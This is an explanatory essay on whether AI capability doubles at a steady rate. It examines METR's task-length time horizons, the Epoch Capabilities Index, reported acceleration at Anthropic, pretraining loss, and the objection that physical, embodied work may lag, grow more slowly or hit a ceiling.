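# Does AI capability double at a steady rate? The evidence, and the objection from embodiment and situated action

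## What a doubling trend claims and what the embodiment objection disputes

Several measures of artificial intelligence double at roughly regular intervals. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers estimate the longest programming task a model can reliably complete, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. This length, called the model's time horizon, doubled about every seven months for several years, and The Indian Express reports a doubling time of three to four months for more recent models. Forecasters extend the trend to 2030 and beyond.

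The embodiment objection is that the tasks used to measure the doubling trend take place entirely on a computer. In physical work, critics argue, a machine must also turn the right information into a suitable movement at the right moment, among moving objects and people. Whether this objection conflicts with the trend depends on what its proponents mean, and working that out takes a little mathematics.

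### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size. If A is the quantity and k is a constant, then dA/dt = kA, and the solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt). The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, so it is also constant. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year and about 1,250 in six years.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as high as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on that axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

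No physical process grows this way forever. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual correction, which subtracts a braking term that starts out tiny: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The result is logistic growth, the standard S-curve, and K is the ceiling at which it levels off. When A is a hundredth of K, the brake takes one percent off the growth rate, far too little to notice in AI data. At a tenth of K it takes off ten percent. A quantity can therefore pass through more than three doublings, from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and still look exponential to anyone with noisy measurements. (On a logarithmic chart the S disappears, and what remains is a straight line that bends over towards the horizontal.)

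Capability could level off after a few more doublings even if a straight line fits the existing data well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed its midpoint in the past.

### From Moore's law to present forecasts

The habit of extending such lines began with computer chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled each year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The projection held, and Moore then slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. Growth at the new pace was still exponential, but it multiplies the number of components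 by 32 over a decade, instead of about 1,000.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil turned this observation about chips into a general law. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic axis, because the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2000. Kurzweil accepted that every single technology follows an S-curve, but argued that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. He counted Moore's law as the fifth in the series. This is still the standard reply to anyone who predicts a ceiling, but it generalises from past successions and does not guarantee that a replacement will be ready on time.

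Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the doubling, did not claim that computing power alone would deliver embodied skill. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, but he called such hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, in which he included "physically moving through the world".

Current forecasts combine trends of this kind with expert opinion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimated dates for such AI had moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They count trends in computing power among the inputs with predictive value. They also found that the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the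 median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that people put the machines to work.

### Inputs, capability and the missing unit

Many of the steadiest doublings are in the inputs to AI rather than its outputs. The research group Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential curves to a wider range of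 series. The table sets some of its results beside Epoch AI's growth rates, converted here into doubling times.

| Quantity | Doubling time in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 6.6 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 9 | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI worldwide, 2013–2024 | 27 | O'Neill and colleagues |
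| New industrial robots installed in China, 2011–2023 | 37 | O'Neill and colleagues |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% success, 2019–2025 | 6.8 | O'Neill and colleagues |

Only the last row measures something that AI systems do. The robot row counts machines that factories installed, and the count would be the same even if the robots' abilities had not improved in twelve years, so it is not evidence that physical ability grows slowly.

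Capability, unlike chips and dollars, does not come in units. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains the problem through temperature. Degrees Celsius mark equal steps, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. "Twice as hot" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. "Twice as capable" needs such a scale too, and nobody has built one. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but hardly 50% better.

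Whether AI capability doubles at a steady rate depends on the measure. Computer chess, for example, has improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of winning. Ord points out that the same progress is exponential on that measure, and both descriptions are correct. Measures of general AI models differ in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. Over the same period, METR's time horizon has multiplied.

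### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues make the strong claim plainly in a paper about economics, which argues that AI developed for the sake of endless growth will be dangerous. To show how fast the technology is moving, they write that extending the trend makes AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

To get the factor of 5,000, O'Neill and colleagues took METR's estimates of the task length that each model completes with 80% success and divided them by GPT-4's. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms for ten OpenAI models, released between February 2019 and November 2025, and extended it to the end of 2030. The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take 86 months, or a little over seven years.

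The number is still sensitive to small errors in the doubling time, because they compound. For the full set of 32 models, the same paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months for the doubling time. Over 86 months, a doubling time of 6.0 months yields a factor of about 20,000, while 7.8 months yields about 2,000. The interval also assumes that the trend line stays straight and covers only uncertainty about its slope.

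The word "capable" brings in a larger assumption, that capability grows in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model progresses from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks 5,000 times as long, which take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. That would be a very large change, but nobody would describe a colleague who can run a two-week project as 5,000 times as capable as one who can only do one-minute chores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success, with its successor Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If time horizon were the same thing as capability, that one version step would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. The projection is best read as a claim only about task length.

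Finally, the sentence uses software tasks to represent tasks in general. O'Neill and colleagues concede that whether the trend applies to real-world tasks "remains to be seen", and the embodiment objection starts from that open question.

### The objection and its three readings

Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts on a physical environment. A person who picks up a wet glass feels it slip and tightens their grip before consciously thinking about friction. Most AI tests involve nothing comparable, since the model receives text or images and returns text or code.

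Situated action means working out what to do as circumstances arise, with plans as only one resource. A cook follows a recipe but also notices things it doesn't list, such as that the pan is too hot or that someone is standing in front of the fridge. The best-known versions of these ideas come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. A related observation in robotics, Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are often harder for machines than chess.

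The objection is that using information to act appropriately in a physical setting is much harder than growth in computation suggests. An older essay, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, gives one reason. Programs mastered Go and StarCraft because a computer can simulate those games millions of times. A simulation of the physical world is only as good as its designers' assumptions, and physical trials run in real time. The essay's examples, robots that fall over at football and fumble unfamiliar objects, come from an earlier generation of machines and prove little about current ones, but the argument about simulation does not depend on them.

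The objection can be read in at least three ways, so its implications for the trend are less clear. The three readings look different on a logarithmic chart, assuming some measure applies to both digital and physical work.

On the first reading there is a **lag**: physical ability follows the same curve a fixed time later, so the chart shows two parallel lines. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. At a doubling time of seven months, physical ability reaches today's digital level in roughly 46 months. At 3.6 months, within the range reported for recent models, it takes 24. Even a thousandfold gap adds less than two years to the 46 months. Believers in the trend therefore tend to dismiss objections of this kind, because on a steep enough exponential even a very large gap amounts to a short delay.

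On the second, physical ability grows exponentially but at a **slower rate**, so its line is straight but shallower. If physical ability doubles every 14 months while digital ability still doubles every seven, physical ability needs 93 months to reach today's digital level. By then the gap has grown from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. Slow real-world trials would produce this pattern if they capped the percentage by which robots can improve each year.

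The third reading is a **ceiling**, where the physical line levels off. Ord's list of possible limits on AI in general includes one that could cause this. Training data lack much contextual information and much that people cannot put into words, so even a very intelligent system might be unable to acquire certain skills. Kurzweil would reply that a new method will lift the ceiling. That may be true, but the forecast would then depend on an invention and no longer on the trend.

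The next table shows all three from the same starting point. The numbers are invented for illustration. Digital ability starts at 100 and doubles every seven months, physical ability starts at 1, and the ceiling is 30.

| Months from now | Digital | Physical, lag | Physical, slower rate (14 months) | Physical, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 400 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 28 | 1,600 | 16 | 4 | 10.7 |
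| 42 | 6,400 | 64 | 8 | 20.6 |
| 56 | 25,600 | 256 | 16 | 26.9 |

After 14 months the lag and the ceiling are nearly indistinguishable, and a burst of fast progress in robotics would fit either. The slower rate looks worst throughout the period shown, but the ceiling eventually leaves physical ability furthest behind. Telling the three apart requires repeated measurements of the same physical tasks over several years, on a scale that also makes sense for work on a computer. A single measurement of how badly robots do today isn't enough, because all three start from the same hundredfold gap.

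## Task-length measurements and the doubling times they give

METR's time horizon has a unit that can double, unlike most measures of general AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it. Models were reaching the top of ordinary benchmarks faster and faster, and nobody had a good way to compare scores across benchmarks. METR used human working time as a common scale, running from seconds to days.

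### From timed experts to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks: 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours, from a collection called RE-Bench. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (the answer is "run.sh"). A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

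METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and METR timed more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, which is one doubling away from each. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on researchers' estimates.

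These experts had no prior familiarity with each task and got the same instructions as the AI. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that an hour on this scale is therefore an hour for a new hire or a freelancer. At the upper end of that range, the choice of reference person alone changes the measured task length by about four doublings.

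Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, trying each one about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see their output. Software marks every attempt as a pass or fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, the pass mark is the level that human experts reached.

The researchers now have, for each model, a list of task lengths and success rates, and they fit a curve to it. Let t be the length of a task in minutes and p the probability that the model succeeds. The curve is

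ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers these log-odds by b. The fitted values of a and b are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight given to each task in a large family of similar ones. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives log₂(t) = a/b, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

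The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026) disputes this for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

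### A worked example, and the trouble with 50%

A hypothetical model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. A 16-minute task is three halvings shorter, which adds 1.8 to the log-odds and gives a success rate of 86%. A 17-hour task is three doublings longer, which lowers the success rate to 14%.

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. Solving 1.386 = 4.2 − 0.6·log₂(t) gives log₂(t) = 4.69, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/b). This ratio doesn't depend on the level a, so if b stays roughly the same from one model to the next, the two horizons must grow at about the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared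 with every 207.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that unreliability is the central weakness of current AI. He is right that the bar is low. On the imaginary model's curve, the horizon is about four minutes at 95% success and 38 seconds at 99%. But the measurements partly answer his objection, because requiring a higher success rate, at least up to 80%, shortens the horizons without slowing their growth.

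There is little evidence about the trend at success rates above 80%, and METR's data contain no measured trend for work that needs a success rate above 95%. METR expects the same trend at 99%, but measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The fitted curve is also least reliable there, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial.

A 50% horizon averages over tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, so it doesn't mean the model has even odds on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

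### The first estimate: about seven months

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a regression to all the frontier models and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They noted that o3 lay above the regression line and that progress might have sped up since 2024.

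They trusted the slope more than any single horizon, with good reason. If the task set happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. If all the horizons were ten times too long, then at 207 days per doubling, AI would reach any given task length a little under two years later than the trend line predicts, but the doubling time would be the same.

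A change in slope is harder to rule out, because it could come from tasks of a different kind from those measured. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by scoring the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of equal length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The gap that the embodiment objection points to therefore looks like a lag rather than a slower rate of improvement. This evidence is limited, since even the messiest tasks were done on a computer and scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work often involves other people, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability.

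The transcripts of failed attempts are also relevant to situated action. In 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, were of this kind, although o1 gave up too early in 16. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, whose failures came from harder tasks. Models had become much better at changing course when something went wrong, but in a setting where a mistake produces a written error message and trying again takes almost no effort, neither of which is true for a robot that drops a glass.

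### January 2026: new tasks and a steeper line

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks. METR responded in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set and kept the old figures for the earliest models.

For models released from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days on both the old and new tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

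The new tasks cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, though the models had not changed. This made the trend line steeper, and the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new task set is better, but acknowledges that its mix of difficulty probably differs from the old one's, because nobody had fixed a rule for which tasks to add. The fall is within the old estimate's margin of error, but it is still a reason to be wary of quoting a doubling time to the nearest week.

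The human times are also a weak point. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

### Twelve hours, give or take

These weaknesses became acute in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The upper bound is more than three and a half doublings above the lower, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

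The upper limit is so imprecise because researchers need tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, including long ones that the model fails. METR had no task longer than 30 hours and few longer than eight, and Opus 4.6 was passing some of the hardest.

With so little data on long tasks, the fit is sensitive to a few failures on short ones. When METR reran the calculation as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record was strictly better than the real one. The curve can fit the real failures on easy tasks only by sloping more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The gentler slope also gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon instead of the usual fifth.

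Dropping the 15% of tasks that are publicly available had an even larger effect, lowering the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of research problems on which Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. A few tasks can change the result a lot. Random error in the human times probably also raises the horizon, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length someone has overestimated. METR's rough and very uncertain correction for this takes 25% to 40% off the 12 hours.

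None of this changes the doubling time much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual experts would, however, shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to its stronger experts, which would compress the top of the scale and affect the slope of the trend.

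### How a forecast from the trend fared

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

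Seven weeks later, in early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. Cotra did not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, but found the underlying results more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), both extremely well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

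By May, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, already above the 20th percentile of the January forecast with more than seven months to go. METR then noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The rest of the forecast could therefore no longer be tested on the scale Cotra had used to make it.

This only partly supports the claim of steady doubling. Extending the trend line was a far better guide than expecting progress to stall, but it underestimated progress because the doubling time shrank from seven months to four. Going from 12-hour tasks in February to 100-hour tasks in December requires a doubling roughly every 3.3 months, about twice the pace of the trend Cotra started from.

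Cotra also raised a doubt about the scale itself. Ten people couldn't usefully divide the work of fixing one bug, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share. In the simplest case, METR accepts this principle and treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most very long projects are like that, an AI that handles 80-hour tasks could manage a project of almost any size by splitting it up, and its horizon would rise sharply with little change in its underlying ability. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Even so, beyond a few weeks, another doubling of the horizon may mean much less than earlier ones.

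### Horizons without written reasoning

Written reasoning lets current models try an approach, find an error and start again. A June 2026 study estimated time horizons for models that had to answer without it. These horizons also grew exponentially, but each doubling took about three times as long.

The slower-rate reading of the embodiment objection predicts this pattern, which appears here between two abilities of the same models in a purely digital setting. The result may also matter more directly for physical work. A person catching a falling cup has no time to write a paragraph first, and if a robot's controller has to react as quickly, the slower trend could be the better guide to its progress. This is a conjecture, because the study did not test movement.

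### November 2026: faster still, with judgment behind

METR has since extended its exhausted task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on the old and new tasks combined. The table compares this with the earlier estimates.

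| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | recent models, old and new tasks | about 110 days | 10-fold |

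The rows cover different periods and tasks, so they do not form a clean series. All of them show faster growth since 2023 than the familiar seven-month doubling time implies. Statisticians would have to determine whether a bent line, two straight lines or some other curve describes this best.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029. A horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, about two years earlier.

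METR also gave the models tasks that software cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

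A likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Code that runs and proofs that check out give a quick, clear reward. The choice of a research question may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then experts can disagree about it. If this explanation is right, the difference depends on how quickly and clearly someone can check the result, which would also be true of physical work. A camera can confirm within seconds that a plate is in the rack, but the quality of a nurse's care for a frightened patient is much harder to score.

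The models' poor results on METR's two judgment tasks are evidence against treating 3.6 months as the doubling time for ability in general, since even some desk work lies outside the trend. They are not direct evidence for the embodiment objection, because neither task requires a body.

Models are also getting better at judgment. METR rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Nobody can say how fast this improvement is, because verbal grades can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

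## Growth rates on other measures and in other kinds of task

The doubling time of 3.6 months was measured on tasks that software can mark, most of which are programming tasks. If AI capability as a whole doubles at a steady rate, a similar rate should appear on measures built in other ways and in other kinds of work.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because benchmarks wear out quickly, no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI treats benchmarks as exam papers of unknown difficulty and models as pupils of unknown ability, a method that comes from educational testing. Suppose C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and s the score as a fraction. Then

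ln(s/(1−s)) = α(C − D)

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%.

Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link the tests they took. Only the difference between C and D affects a test score, so the scale's zero and the size of a point can be chosen freely. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). Because the zero is arbitrary, the index has no doubling time of its own.

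### From index points to doublings

In METR's curve, the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), where a is the model's overall strength and b is how much each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success. Epoch AI's formula also measures strength in log-odds. If a rises by a fixed amount for each point on Epoch AI's index, and b stays the same, each point multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Linear growth on the index then corresponds to exponential growth in task length, with a constant doubling time.

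The number of points per doubling has to be estimated from data, and one rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, also 4.3 months. The match adds little independent support, because the conversion rate can only be estimated from models that have both scores. The rule is also rough. At four points per doubling, the doubling time would be 3.4 months, and at six it would be 5.1.

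Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating task lengths from index scores greatly overstates what AI can do in real research work, which is messier than any benchmark. Converting the scores to task lengths can't resolve this objection, because it only turns one benchmark result into another.

Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The rate of 14 points a year and the 4.3-month figure therefore describe the period after this speed-up.

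### Anthropic's faster year

The growth rate may have changed again since. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is highly uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

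The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a recent slope of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the horizon of Anthropic's best models would have gone from doubling every 3.9 months to every 2.1 months. METR has not published a measured horizon that grows this fast, and the AECI data include models that Anthropic has not released.

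Part of the steepening may be a single jump. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay also finds that the data fit well with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The difference matters a lot for forecasts because a jump raises the line once without changing the doubling time, while a steeper slope shortens every later doubling.

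The estimated speedup also depends on the comparison used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR, that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

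METR also used evidence other than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders can check only the AECI chart. The chart is evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the factor is closer to 1.4 or 2.

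### What a doubled pace requires of the inputs

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. Task horizons have been doubling more than twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and thinks that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, now comes from the company's use of AI in its own research.

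Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help for the overall rate of progress to double. Overall progress depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate s, the total rate is c + s. If the total doubles to 2c + 2s while c stays fixed, algorithmic progress must rise from s to c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. That is 2.5 times if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times if they contributed equally. Cotra's estimate is in the same range.

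Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times through labour alone therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra raises the present figure to about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

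On this model, research effort must keep growing to hold the doubling time constant, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If AI supplies the growing effort, the doubling time could stay constant or shorten. Progress would slow if AI's contribution stopped growing, even before anyone reached a physical limit.

### Google's steady line, and averages that bend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress and a steady rise in its internal capability index, according to Decrypt, although AI was writing most of its production code. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. DeepMind uses its own index, so nobody can compare its slope directly with Anthropic's, but its October report is a reason not to assume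 that one developer's acceleration holds across the industry.

The combined growth rate of several companies can also rise when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier AI companies' revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so the doubling time fell from 7.2 months to 5.4 and then to four. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. The sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always bends upwards on a logarithmic chart until the faster one dominates. A score that pools several kinds of ability could accelerate for the same reason.

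### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks test finished models, whereas pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text in its first stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging, and one given 50% adds 0.69.

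OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, reports the loss of the company's successive models on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been posing open mathematical problems to a system that began to produce groundbreaking results when the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and about eleven months at the second. The ratio depends on how the analyst fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports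 a range of roughly four to ten.

Some of this has a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up around March 2026, when two years of research went into a single model. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, with automation playing a smaller part. If gw is right, the figure of seven compares a period of catching up with a period of stalled progress, and neither is a good guide to the long-run rate.

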